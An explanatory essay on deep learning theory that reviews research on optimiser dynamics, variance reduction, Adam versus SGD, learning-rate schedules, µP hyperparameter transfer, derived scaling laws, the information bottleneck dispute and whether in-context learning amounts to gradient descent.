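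They also derived a central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. When they removed the curvature penalty from the equation, the simulated optimiser entered sharper regions, took smaller steps and reduced the loss more slowly. RMSProp therefore gains speed both by steering towards flatter regions and by adapting its steps to the local curvature.

The predictions are less accurate at higher learning rates, after very large spikes, and in networks with abrupt nonlinear functions such as the ReLU. They are also often less accurate for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, than for squared error. The derivation is informal, assumes progressive sharpening, and does not cover small batches or momentum. Simulating the flow takes so much computation that Cohen and colleagues could use only small networks and data sets.

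These are serious restrictions, since most large models are trained with small batches, momentum and cross-entropy. Still, the central flow describes real, though small, networks, and it could easily have been wrong. It fits the approach of Simon and colleagues, who count the edge of stability among deep learning's simple empirical laws and prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to rigorous worst-case bounds.

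### A faster method that wasn't

Variance-reduction methods remove some of the noise that small batches add to the gradients. The simplest, SVRG, occasionally stores a snapshot w̃ of the weights and computes the full gradient there. Each later step then uses

∇fᵢ(w) − ∇fᵢ(w̃) + ∇f(w̃)

in place of ∇fᵢ(w), where fᵢ is the loss on a randomly chosen example and f is the average loss. The correction doesn't change the expected step. If the example's gradients at w and w̃ have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the corrected estimate is 2(1 − ρ) times the original. It vanishes when ρ is 1 and doubles when ρ is 0.

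On smooth, strongly convex problems (those whose curvature stays above some positive constant), stochastic variance reduced gradient (SVRG) provably shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor per pass through the data, a rate that ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) cannot match. In *On the Ineffectiveness of Variance Reduced Optimization for Deep Learning*, Defazio and Bottou (2018) tested whether deep networks also benefit from SVRG.

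The theory assumes that each example has one fixed loss function, but two common techniques violate this assumption. Random data augmentation alters the image every time, and batch normalisation (which rescales a layer's outputs using averages over the current batch) makes the loss on one image depend on the others in the batch. Defazio and Bottou worked around both by reusing each image's random alterations and restoring the normalisation statistics after each snapshot calculation. They left out dropout, another source of randomness.

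SVRG needs more computation per step, so they estimated that it has to cut the variance to less than a third to be worthwhile. By the formula above, that takes a correlation of more than 0.83. On CIFAR-10, SVRG cut the variance by a factor of two to four in LeNet, an old network with about 62,000 weights. In two modern networks with 1.5 and 1.7 million weights, it increased the variance for most of each pass through the data until the learning rate was first cut, after 150 passes. Even 2% of the way through a pass, the variance was only halved, and by 11% it was higher than without SVRG. Taking snapshots more often would therefore have added far more computation than it saved.

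The larger network they examined in detail moved away from its snapshot much faster than LeNet did, although the measured curvature was similar. Its stored gradients soon bore little resemblance to the current ones. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function, which the theory requires, helped only slightly. The main cause of the failure was therefore that the weights moved too far between snapshots, rather than the most easily listed violations of the theory's assumptions.

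This result doesn't rule out other variance reduction methods. In *Variance Reduction in Deep Learning*, Tondji, Kashubin and Cisse (2021) agreed that variance reduction had been less successful in large-scale deep learning than elsewhere, but reported faster training on CIFAR and ImageNet with a new method that uses several momentum terms.

### Adam and gradient noise

Noise also featured in a popular explanation of why Adam trains language models so much better than SGD. Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues observed in 2020 that gradient noise has heavier tails in language tasks than in image tasks, so extreme errors are more common. They suggested that Adam handles such errors better than SGD.

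If heavy-tailed noise is the main reason Adam outperforms SGD, Adam's advantage should shrink as the noise does. In *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) increased the batch size in stages up to the whole training set, which removes the noise, and chose the best learning rate for each method at each batch size. On two text-prediction data sets and a question-answering task, the gap in training loss grew because Adam benefited more from the larger batches than SGD did. Heavy-tailed noise may still affect training with small batches, but it can't explain an advantage that persists without noise.

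They then looked for a simpler method that behaves like Adam. They tried sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction. It did badly with small batches, sometimes worse than SGD, but with full batches and momentum it closed most of the gap to Adam. This narrows the question to why equal steps help with language, which is still unexplained.

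Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, proposed that Adam's advantage comes from word frequencies, since a few words are very common and a great many are rare. If each word had its own weights, a word that makes up one in 10,000 of the training text would contribute a gradient about 1,000 times smaller than a word that makes up one in ten, and gradient descent would learn it more slowly. Sign descent ignores the size of the gradient. They observed that gradient descent reduced the loss on rare words more slowly, and reproduced the effect in image networks and linear models by making some classes rare. They also proved that, for a linear model in continuous time, gradient descent is slow on rare classes and sign descent is not.

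That proof assumes a linear model and infinitely small steps, two of the idealisations that caused trouble elsewhere. They seem harmless here, because real transformers also learn rare classes slowly.

### A convex theory of learning-rate schedules

Engineers usually change the learning rate during training. One common schedule lowers it along a cosine curve. Another, called warmup-stable-decay, keeps it constant for most of training and then lowers it to zero in a final cooldown, during which the loss drops sharply. Engineers developed both schedules mostly by experiment.

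Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, compared such schedules with a bound for SGD on convex losses. Let ηₖ be the learning rate at step k, Aₖ the sum of the learning rates from step k to the last step T, and Qₖ the sum of their squares. If the weights start at distance D from the minimum and the gradients have a typical size of at most G, then the expected loss at the last step exceeds the minimum by at most

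(D² + G²Q₁)/(2A₁) + (G²/2) Σ ηₖQₖ/(AₖAₖ₊₁), summed over k from 1 to T − 1

The second part is larger when the learning rate stays high until the end. With a constant rate η, its terms, counted backwards from the end, are η, η/2, η/3 and so on, and their sum grows with the logarithm of T. A cooldown removes this logarithmic growth. For 50,000 steps, the bound is about 3.5·DG/√T with the best constant rate and about 2.2·DG/√T with a cooldown over the last 20% of training.

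When Schaipp and colleagues plotted the bound over training, it closely resembled the loss curves of a language model with 210 million weights, including the sudden drop during the cooldown. The bound also implies that the best peak learning rate is about twice as high for the cosine schedule as for the schedule with a cooldown, and that it falls as one over the square root of the training length. Both predictions match earlier experiments. A more standard bound, on the best loss so far rather than the latest loss, doesn't have this shape.

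A similar shape would be weak evidence by itself, so they used the bound to choose learning rates. Nobody knows D or G for a real network, but if G stays constant, both cancel when we compare the best learning rates for two schedules. The theory can therefore predict the ratio:

- If an engineer has found the best rate for a 20% cooldown, the best rate for a schedule that declines in a straight line from the start should be about twice as high. Tests on a model with 124 million weights agreed almost perfectly. The straight-line schedule reached a validation loss of 2.9535, against 2.9660 for the best run with a 20% cooldown.
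- If an engineer extends a run to twice its planned length, the rate for the additional constant phase should drop to 0.525 of its earlier value, and for four times the length to 0.375. This lowered the final loss by about 0.01 compared with leaving the rate unchanged. Without the adjustment, the same improvement would have taken about 6% or 7% more training.

The gains are small and the models tiny by current standards, but the theory supplied the numbers in advance.

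Almost every assumption of the bound is false here. The loss isn't convex, and the experiments used a variant of Adam, while the theory describes plain SGD. Schaipp and colleagues say they can't explain why the convex theory matches so well. A partial explanation may be that the bound doesn't limit the curvature or require the loss to fall at every step, so the edge of stability doesn't contradict it. The bound does need gradients that stay large. When Schaipp and colleagues let the gradient size G shrink towards zero in the formula, the sudden drop during the cooldown disappeared.

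The theory's prediction failed in the experiments with SVRG, where the loss was just as far from convex. SVRG speeds up training only if gradients at the snapshot still resemble the current ones, and in large networks they didn't. The schedule predictions depend mainly on the sum of the learning rates and the size of the gradients. A false assumption can therefore invalidate one prediction but not another, so an engineer can't tell whether a prediction will hold just from knowing that the loss isn't convex.

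## Which theories have predicted what large networks do?

Schaipp and colleagues' bound helped engineers transfer a learning rate from one schedule to another. Maximal update parameterisation (µP), the best-known practical success of deep learning theory, is a set of rules for scaling initial weights and learning rates with a network's width, so that a learning rate tuned on a small network also suits a much larger one. Later experiments confirmed that learning rates transfer this way in language models with billions of parameters, but contradicted much of the reasoning that led to the prediction. Theorists have also derived how fast the loss of small language models falls with more data. Researchers disagree about whether these few results are the start of a general theory.

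### Why the best learning rate depends on width

Training a large language model is too expensive to repeat with a dozen learning rates. Engineers would rather tune a small model and copy its settings, but the best learning rate usually changes with model size. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and found that the best rate changed roughly tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192. The best rate for the narrowest network worked very badly on the widest.

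They explain the problem with a network that has one input, one output and n linear hidden neurons. Its output is

f(x) = (v·u)x

where u lists the n incoming weights and v the n outgoing ones. Under the standard rules, the entries of u start at a typical size of 1 and those of v at 1/√n, which keeps v·u at about the same size for every width. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 adds θu to v and θv to u, where θ is a number of order 1 that depends on the example and the loss. The output becomes

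f(x) = (v·u + θ u·u + θ v·v + θ² u·v)x

Here u·u is a sum of n squares, so it is about n, while v·v is about 1. With 10,000 neurons, a single step changes the output by about 10,000θx.

Dividing the learning rate by n stops the explosion, but the incoming weights then contribute nothing to learning in a wide network. The term θ u·u, which comes from the change in v, shrinks to about θ, while the term θ v·v, which comes from the change in u, shrinks to about θ/n and vanishes as the network widens. The infinite-width limit is therefore the lazy regime again.

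µP instead gives each layer its own learning rate. In this network, the entries of v start at 1/n, the learning rate is 1/n for v and n for u, and both terms come to about θ at every width. Each hidden neuron's output also changes by an amount of order 1, so the network learns features. The general rule is that an update should change the outputs of every layer by an amount that does not depend on width, and that is as large as stability allows.

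Adam needs different exponents because it moves every weight by roughly the learning rate. A neuron in a hidden layer adds up n inputs. If the changes in its weights line up with those inputs, they push the sum in the same direction, and the learning rate has to fall as 1/n. If they don't line up, the changes partly cancel and 1/√n is enough. µP assumes the first case, called full alignment. The embedding layer looks up a list of numbers for each word fragment instead of adding up n inputs, so its learning rate doesn't depend on n.

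### A 6.7-billion-parameter model tuned through a small one

Yang and colleagues found that, with µP, the best learning rate for a CIFAR-10 network of width 128 was also the best at width 8,192. They then tuned a language model of width 256, with about 40 million weights, and copied the settings to a version of GPT-3 with width 4,096 and 6.7 billion weights. The tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model. The large model had a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with GPT-3's original settings, and performed about as well as the published GPT-3 model twice its size.

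Yang and colleagues report two flaws in that comparison. The baseline used a different form of attention by mistake, and they trained the µP model at higher numerical precision because it kept diverging. Their other experiments are cleaner. They tuned a 13-million-weight model and copied the settings to BERT-large, which has 350 million weights. This lowered BERT-large's test loss to 1.683, from 1.731 with the published settings. Copying the settings without µP made training diverge.

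Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) report in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* that developers of several openly documented language models have since used versions of µP. They think some commercial developers probably do too.

Yang and colleagues also described a puzzle. Tuning on a small model is useful only if its best learning rate has settled while its loss is still well above the large model's, but a theorem about infinite width doesn't show that the learning rate settles sooner than the loss. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) gives a condition on how fast each must converge. Suppose that at width n the loss is about n^(−α) above its limit and the best setting is about n^(−β) away from its own limit. Near the minimum, the loss is roughly a parabola in the setting, so copying the small model's setting raises the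 large model's loss by about n^(−2β). Tuning on a small model saves computation if this increase shrinks faster than the loss gap, which requires β > α/2. With α = ½ and β = 1, for instance, making the small model four times wider halves its loss gap but reduces the increase from copying 16-fold.

### Four parameterisations that transfer

Yang and colleagues argued that µP should be the only parameterisation that allows transfer across width. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, tested this on tens of thousands of language models with up to 26.8 billion weights. They derived separate learning-rate rules for each type of layer under four parameterisations, and tuned a few constants on a small model. If a rule accounts for width perfectly, the best remaining base rate is the same at every width, and a power law fitted to it has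 an exponent of zero. With Adam, they found:

| Parameterisation | Exponent of the best base rate | Loss of the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.05 | 2.572 |
| NTK | −0.02 | 2.591 |
| µP | −0.06 | 2.599 |
| Mean-field | 0.26 | 2.633 |

An exponent of −0.06 means the best learning rate falls by only about a quarter when the width grows 128-fold. So µP's prediction held, but two other parameterisations did just as well, and the mean-field one improved when Everett and colleagues fixed a numerical problem with the small constant in Adam's denominator. The standard parameterisation gave the lowest loss, and its model with 15.3 billion weights beat the µP model with 26.8 billion. µP had looked better in 2022 partly because Yang and colleagues gave it tuned constants and a separate learning rate for each layer, while the standard model had a single global rate.

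The claim that µP was unique depended on the assumption that changes in the last hidden layer align with the initial output weights. If they do, a standard network can't learn features at infinite width with any stable learning rates. When Everett and colleagues dropped this assumption, all four parameterisations could learn features at infinite width.

They also measured the alignment between each layer's weights and its inputs, on a scale from 0.5 (none) to 1 (full). It varied a good deal during training. In µP models the output layer briefly exceeded 0.9, but the other layers they plotted stayed below 0.8. The assumption of full alignment is therefore false for most of training. Yet with Adam, the learning-rate rules derived from it transferred much better than rules that assume no alignment. Under the no-alignment rules, the best base learning rate still fell faster than one over the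 square root of the width.

The right exponent may lie in between. In a normalised variant of the transformer, *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) found that neither extreme matched the measured alignment, and that scaling the learning rate as width^(−3/4) gave essentially perfect transfer. For a network 16 times wider, this rule divides the rate by 8, whereas the two extremes would divide it by 16 or 4. The form of the rule still comes from theory, but the exponent was found by experiment.

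### Which part of µP does the work?

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, took µP apart. For a transformer of width n trained with Adam and weight decay, it differs in four ways from a standard parameterisation that divides every learning rate by n:

| | Standard | µP |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of the embedding layer | proportional to 1/n | constant |
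| Learning rate of the normalisation layers | proportional to 1/n | constant |
| Variance of the initial output weights | proportional to 1/n | proportional to 1/n² |
| Divisor for attention scores between vectors of length d | √d | d |

They trained models with all 16 combinations. Almost all of µP's advantage came from the first row, the embedding layer's learning rate. Standard models transferred about as well as µP when they used µP's rate for that layer, and lowering the rate in µP brought back the instabilities of the standard version. This agrees with the results of Everett and colleagues, whose best recipe for Adam used standard initial weights, a constant rate for the embedding layer and rates proportional to 1/n elsewhere.

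Both versions in this comparison divide the hidden layers' learning rate by the width. Kosson and colleagues questioned that rule too. For a single layer, they write

relative change in the outputs = alignment ratio × relative change in the weights

The alignment ratio measures how well the update lines up with the layer's inputs, relative to how well the existing weights do. At the start of training, the weights are random and barely line up with the inputs, so the ratio grows as the square root of the width. µP compensates by making relative updates smaller in wider networks. But in LLaMA-type language models, the ratio soon fell to about 1 at every width, and from then on µP's updates were too small for the wider networks.

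Kosson and colleagues found that weight decay corrected this if they scaled it in a particular way. At each step, the usual version multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay coefficient. The growth from updates and the shrinkage from decay eventually balance, and the relative size of an update then depends only on √(ηλ). Suppose a network becomes 16 times wider and µP divides η by 16. If λ stays the same, the later relative updates are a quarter of their size in the narrow network. If the engineer also multiplies λ by 16, they stay the same size. Learning rates transferred well in the second case and poorly in the first. (Everett and colleagues used no weight decay in their main experiments. The weights then keep growing, which Kosson and colleagues found also makes the relative updates similar across widths.)

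In these experiments, µP's scaling of the hidden layers was right only for a short time before weight decay overrode it. Kosson and colleagues conclude that the scaling mainly acts as a learning-rate warm-up, an initial period of smaller steps. They obtained good transfer without the scaling by adding an explicit exponential warm-up, although this sometimes needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. A long linear warm-up did not work as well.

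They trace the failure of the alignment assumption to the order of the limits. The theory lets the width go to infinity while the batch size stays fixed, so each example's update mostly affects its own output. But their batches contained about a million word fragments and their layers had at most 6,144 inputs, so interference from the other examples dominated. The NTK theorem had a similar problem with the size of the training set.

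### A correct prediction with a doubtful explanation

Duhem's argument about failed predictions also applies to successful ones. A correct prediction supports the assumptions behind it as a group, but does not show that each one is true. µP's central prediction was risky and useful, and it held for models far larger than those theorists usually test. The proposed mechanism also has direct support at the very start of training. Over the first four steps, Yang and colleagues found that the outputs and attention scores of standard transformers changed more as width increased, while under µP the size of these changes stayed about the same. The later measurements contradict the mechanism for the rest of training.

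An engineer who changes only the width can ignore this explanation, but one who also changes something else needs it to know which changes are safe. Yang and colleagues had also copied settings to deeper models and longer runs with some success, but only experiments supported doing so. In tests on image classification, *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), which proposes a rival recipe, found that µP transferred well across width but not to a much deeper network. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that longer runs need a lower peak learning rate under µP, falling as one over the cube root of the number of steps. By that rule, a run four times as long needs 0.63 times the rate, whereas Schaipp and colleagues' convex bound implies 0.5. Neither result refutes µP's theory, which covers changes in width at a fixed number of steps. In Musgrave's terms, these restrictions are domain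 assumptions, and the recipe should come with a warning about them.

### Measured and derived scaling laws

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues showed that the loss of language models falls as a power law in the amount of training data, the number of weights and the computation used. For data, such a neural scaling law has the form

L(P) − L∞ ≈ A·P^(−α)

where P is the number of word fragments in the training text and L∞ is the loss that no amount of data can remove. If α is 0.1, ten times as much data removes about 21% of the rest.

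Engineers fit the power law's constants, A and α, to small runs and extrapolate to large ones. These extrapolations guide very expensive decisions, but they don't test a theory, because a fitted curve would look the same whatever caused it. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws, which Kepler found from observations before Newton explained them. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent, and that no framework can reliably predict exponents across realistic settings.

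They cite Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, as recent progress. This work derives α from two properties of the text:

1. The correlation between two word fragments weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β).
2. A sample of P fragments measures such correlations with an error of about 1/√P. A model can therefore detect a correlation only if n^(−β) is larger than 1/√P, which limits the context it can use to a length of about P^(1/(2β)).
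3. The next fragment becomes easier to predict as the context gets longer. The remaining uncertainty approaches its minimum as n^(−γ).
4. Inserting the longest usable context into step 3 gives an excess loss of about P^(−γ/(2β)), so α = γ/(2β).

For example, if β were 1 and γ were 0.3, a hundred times as much text would make the usable context ten times longer and halve the excess loss.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ and β on WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and TinyStories (short stories written by language models), then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers from scratch on different amounts of each. The slope of the loss curves matched γ/(2β) well, especially for models with long contexts, and the formula has no adjustable constants. The theory also predicts that the learning curves for different context lengths should fall onto a single curve when rescaled by powers of n,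 and they approximately did.

One of the two inputs, γ, does come from trained networks. Counting every possible context is infeasible, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from a well-trained model's losses at different context lengths. They got consistent values from three architectures (about 0.33 for TinyStories), which suggests that γ is a property of the text. This is still a real prediction, because how one model's loss depends on context length doesn't by itself determine how loss depends on the amount of training data.

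The derivation also assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever context it can detect. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods. The formula applies only when the amount of training data limits performance, so it doesn't predict what happens when developers enlarge a model or use more computation. Within those limits, it gives a number that an experiment could have contradicted, unlike most of the theorems in earlier sections.

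### The dispute over learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues think a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging and propose calling it learning mechanics. Their evidence comes from five bodies of work: solvable toy models, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, theories of hyperparameters, and behaviour that recurs across systems. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

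They want a theory that starts from first principles, makes quantitative claims about average behaviour that experiments can refute, and is explicit about where it stops applying. They concede that theory plays little role in the daily practice of deep learning, and that the theory behind µP does not fully explain why µP succeeds at practical widths.

LawrenceC was more sceptical in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong in April 2026. In *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, he argued that the random-label experiment had ended the field's hopes of explaining generalisation with classical bounds. He considered Nagarajan and Kolter's later result equally damaging. In the comments, he wrote that learning mechanics seemed to have "just dropped the level of ambition so much as to be uninteresting". He favoured more research on theory, but thought a new approach should offer either a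 clear new insight, as relativity did in physics, or interesting experimental results.

One commenter objected that the random-label experiment did not undermine some bounds that were already in a standard textbook in 2014. Like the compression bounds discussed earlier, these bounds give better guarantees for simpler functions within a huge class. On this view, theorists only needed to find the right measure of simplicity. The objection is a fair correction to the essay's title, but the later comparisons of complexity measures suggest that finding such a measure is most of the problem.

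Dmitry Vaintrob, who works on mean-field theory, replied by imagining that physicists before the Second World War had needed to know whether the Sun would destroy the Earth. They had rough heuristics, an exact solution for hydrogen, and several limits that each described part of the truth. None of these explained the Sun, but physicists eventually explained it by improving and combining them. Vaintrob thinks toy models and infinite-width limits may play the same role, and that it is a mistake to reject them because each explains so little.

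LawrenceC answered that physicists already knew a lot about the Sun by the 1930s. They had worked out what it was made of from its spectral lines, and the slight loss of mass when hydrogen becomes helium suggested its source of energy. He sees only rudimentary equivalents in deep learning, where researchers still don't know how training produces capable systems. The analogy is a good argument for patience but a weaker one for confidence, because a theory that was going to fail might also explain very little at this stage.

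A few days later, LawrenceC partly withdrew his criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had thought of µP as the isolated work of one brilliant researcher, Greg Yang. After more reading, he saw that Yang had built on earlier studies of how signals pass through random deep networks and on the mean-field theory of networks with one hidden layer. He now accepts that at least one tradition in the field has made cumulative progress and produced falsifiable predictions that have held up in practice.

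He withdrew only some of his claims. He still thinks that we are far from an established theory of why overparameterised networks generalise, why particular architectures work and which features they learn, and that the mean-field tradition doesn't address the puzzles raised by the two papers. The tests of µP support this mixed verdict. They confirm that the tradition produced a useful rule, but the accompanying explanation needed substantial repair.

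Commenters on that post also discussed singular learning theory, which relates a solution's simplicity to the volume of weight space around it. Even a defender of the theory claimed only that it shows how Bayesian learning with very large models can generalise. Bayesian learning averages over all settings of the weights according to their probability, while gradient descent follows one path, and nobody has yet shown that the two lead to the same kind of solution.

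### What the successful predictions have in common

µP, the derived scaling exponent, the central flow and the schedule predictions all concern aggregate quantities, such as the loss or the typical change in a layer's outputs. None of them tracks what individual neurons learn. Apart from the central flow, they also predict comparisons across scale or between schedules. µP cannot give an engineer the best learning rate for a network, only a way to obtain it from a smaller one, and Cagnetta and colleagues' formula gives the slope of the loss curve without its height. Unknown constants cancel in such comparisons, whereas a generalisation bound needs all its constants to be small before it excludes anything.

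Theorists also chose their idealisations to match behaviour that researchers had already observed. Yang and Hu looked for an infinite-width limit in which features change because real networks learn features. The central flow assumes progressive sharpening, which Cohen and colleagues had already measured. But the NTK's scaling matched only how engineers set starting weights.

Besides aggregation and comparison, a theory needs an account of how training changes the network. The spectral bound also reduces a network to one number, but that number moved in the wrong direction with more data because nobody had worked out how training would change the norms in the bound. µP's derivation starts by calculating how far an update moves each layer as width changes. The calculation was accurate only early in training, but because it was explicit, Kosson and colleagues could measure where it went wrong.

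## How can one find out which assumptions matter?

Kosson and colleagues could repair the explanation of µP because it contained a quantity, the alignment ratio, that they could measure during training. Few theorems contain such a quantity, so researchers usually have to measure something else the proof relies on, change one part of the network, or look for a predicted pattern in a real model. Philosophers and statisticians have also suggested deriving the result again from different assumptions and comparing how the simplified system and the real one work.

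### Measuring what a proof uses

Nobody can check whether the loss of a large network is convex everywhere, but convergence proofs use convexity only to get an inequality between a few quantities along the path of training. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) measured those quantities directly in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*. If the inequality fails, the proof doesn't apply, even if convexity is replaced with another assumption that implies the same inequality.

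For convex losses the inequality is

Σ (L(θₜ) − L(θ\*)) ≤ Σ ∇L(θₜ) · (θₜ − θ\*)

where the sums run over the training steps and θ\* is a reference point, here the final weights of an earlier run. The usual proof then puts a limit on the right-hand side. Tran and colleagues call the right side divided by the left the convexity ratio. It is at least 1 for a convex loss. A ratio of 0.5 only doubles the guaranteed error, but a negative ratio makes the argument useless. They also measured convexity on a smaller scale, by checking whether the loss at the previous weights lay above the tangent line at the current ones.

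| Network and data | Convex from one step to the next? | Convexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Yes, on average | Above 0.5 with momentum, above 1 with AdamW (Adam with weight decay) |
| BERT on web text | Switches back and forth | Between 0.1 and 1 |
| GPT-2 on the Pile, a mixed text collection | Yes, on average | Negative |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | No | Similar lack of convexity |

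The GPT-2 loss looked convex from step to step but not relative to the end point, and only the second result is relevant to the convergence proof.

Most proofs for non-convex losses rely on some version of the descent lemma. Tran and colleagues tested these proofs by measuring the update correlation, which is the product of the step just taken and the gradient at the new weights, estimated on a fresh batch. A negative value means the loss is still falling in the direction of the step. The correlation was negative in simple convex problems but positive, on average, in almost every deep network. The exception was GPT-2 on the Pile, where the correlation was negative but became positive when they shuffled the data or used other text. They conclude that analysis based on the descent lemma is problematic in practice.

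I think that goes slightly too far. If the single weight from the earlier examples has a sharpness of 150 and the learning rate is 0.01, one step moves w to −0.5w. This is past the minimum, so the gradient changes sign and the update correlation is positive. But the loss has fallen by three quarters, and the descent lemma covers this step because the sharpness is below 200. For plain gradient descent, a positive correlation rules out the common proof assumption that the learning rate is below one over the sharpness, but the descent lemma can still apply.

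Tran and colleagues also changed the algorithm to suit a theory. They multiplied each step by a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The expected change in the loss then equals the expected product of the new gradient and the unscaled step, even if the loss is not convex and its curvature is not bounded. In GPT-2 training, the running total of these products closely followed the running total of the loss changes.

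Measuring whether an assumption holds can still mislead, because a prediction may be correct even when the assumptions behind its proof are false. Schaipp and colleagues' convex bound gave good learning rates for language models. But the convexity ratio in the GPT-2 runs was negative, so someone who had measured only the ratio would have rejected the bound.

### Changing one component

A dispute about information in neural networks shows what a researcher can learn by replacing a single part. The mutual information between an input X and a layer's activations T is the number of bits T reveals about X. According to the information bottleneck account, a good layer keeps the information that helps predict the label and discards the rest.

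In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked how much information the layers of 50 small networks held about the input and the label during training. The layers first gained information about both, then lost information about the input during a much longer compression phase. This compression was surprising because nothing in the loss rewards it, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed it to the noise in stochastic gradient descent. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), they also believed that the compression phase makes networks generalise. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) restates their view that layers end up very close to the best possible trade-off between compressing the input and keeping information about the label.

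One of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own results already made the link between compression and generalisation look doubtful. When they trained the networks on only 5% of the input patterns, compression also removed information about the label, and they attributed much of the overfitting to this compression.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, replaced the activation function. The original networks used tanh, which saturates (flattens out) near −1 and 1. With the ReLU, which has no upper limit, the compression phase generally disappeared, and they found no clear link between compression and generalisation. Compression also appeared in tanh networks trained on full batches, without the gradient noise that was supposed to cause it.

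They explained the result with a single neuron that multiplies a Gaussian input by a weight w. To estimate information, one sorts the neuron's output into bins and counts how many bits the bin reveals. With 30 equal bins between −1 and 1 for tanh, and as many bins of the same width as necessary for the ReLU, the calculation gives:

| Weight w | tanh neuron (bits) | ReLU neuron (bits) |
|---|---|---|
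| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

Weights tend to grow during training. As they grow, the tanh neuron's information first rises, then falls because nearly all its outputs land in the two end bins. The ReLU neuron's information keeps rising.

The table also shows a problem with the measurement. A network without internal noise computes T from X by a fixed rule. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's networks had 4,096 possible inputs, and if each produces even slightly different activations, the layer identifies the input exactly. The true mutual information is then 12 bits throughout training, so compression is impossible and the changes on the graphs came from the bins. For continuous inputs, the true mutual information is usually infinite.

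Goldfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, added noise inside the network to make the mutual information between inputs and activations meaningful. They still observed compression in some cases, and traced it to the clustering of activations from inputs of the same class. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, fitted the bins used for estimation to the activations. They also found some compression without saturation, but only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation.

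So the swap had changed both the network and how well the bins suited its outputs, but it still refuted the general claim. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) rightly says that the experiments reject a universal compression phase at the end of training, but not every role for compression.

### Looking for gradient descent inside a language model

Language models can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, even though their weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning, and one theory is that the model runs gradient descent internally while it processes the examples.

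The theory starts from the attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the text. The layer compares a query vector from one position with a key vector from each of the others, then adds up the value vectors from those positions, weighted by how well each key matches the query. Before adding, standard attention uses softmax to convert the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1, while linear attention skips this step.

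Now suppose the prompt contains N examples of a linear rule, each an input xᵢ with its answer yᵢ, followed by a new input x. A linear model that starts at zero and takes one gradient step on these examples predicts

(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

Linear attention computes exactly this sum if the keys are the xᵢ, the query is x, and the values are the yᵢ multiplied by η/N. For the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, a new input of 3, and η/N = 0.1, one step and one layer both give 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. The right answer is 6, and a second step or layer raises the prediction to 4.5.

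von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out this construction and then checked whether training would find it. They trained a single linear-attention layer on random regression problems, mostly with ten inputs and ten examples. Its loss matched that of one gradient step, and its predictions aligned almost perfectly. Weights halfway between the trained and constructed ones worked equally well, which is better evidence than matching losses. They conjectured that language models learn in context by similar mechanisms, but expected their results to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

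Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, pointed out that two claims had become mixed up. One is that some weights make a transformer carry out gradient descent. The other is that training on ordinary text produces such weights. The toy models had trained on nothing but regression prompts, so they supported only the first claim. Shen and colleagues then tested the second on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights:

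- The construction requires more than 99.99% of the numbers in the key and query matrices to be zero. Far fewer of LLaMA's were even close to zero.
- Full-batch gradient descent ignores the order of the examples. LLaMA's output distribution depended on the order of eight examples in its prompt, and more strongly than when Shen and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same examples one after another.
- They compared the ten likeliest next tokens (word fragments) after in-context learning with the ten likeliest after fine-tuning on the same examples. These lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the examples in different orders.

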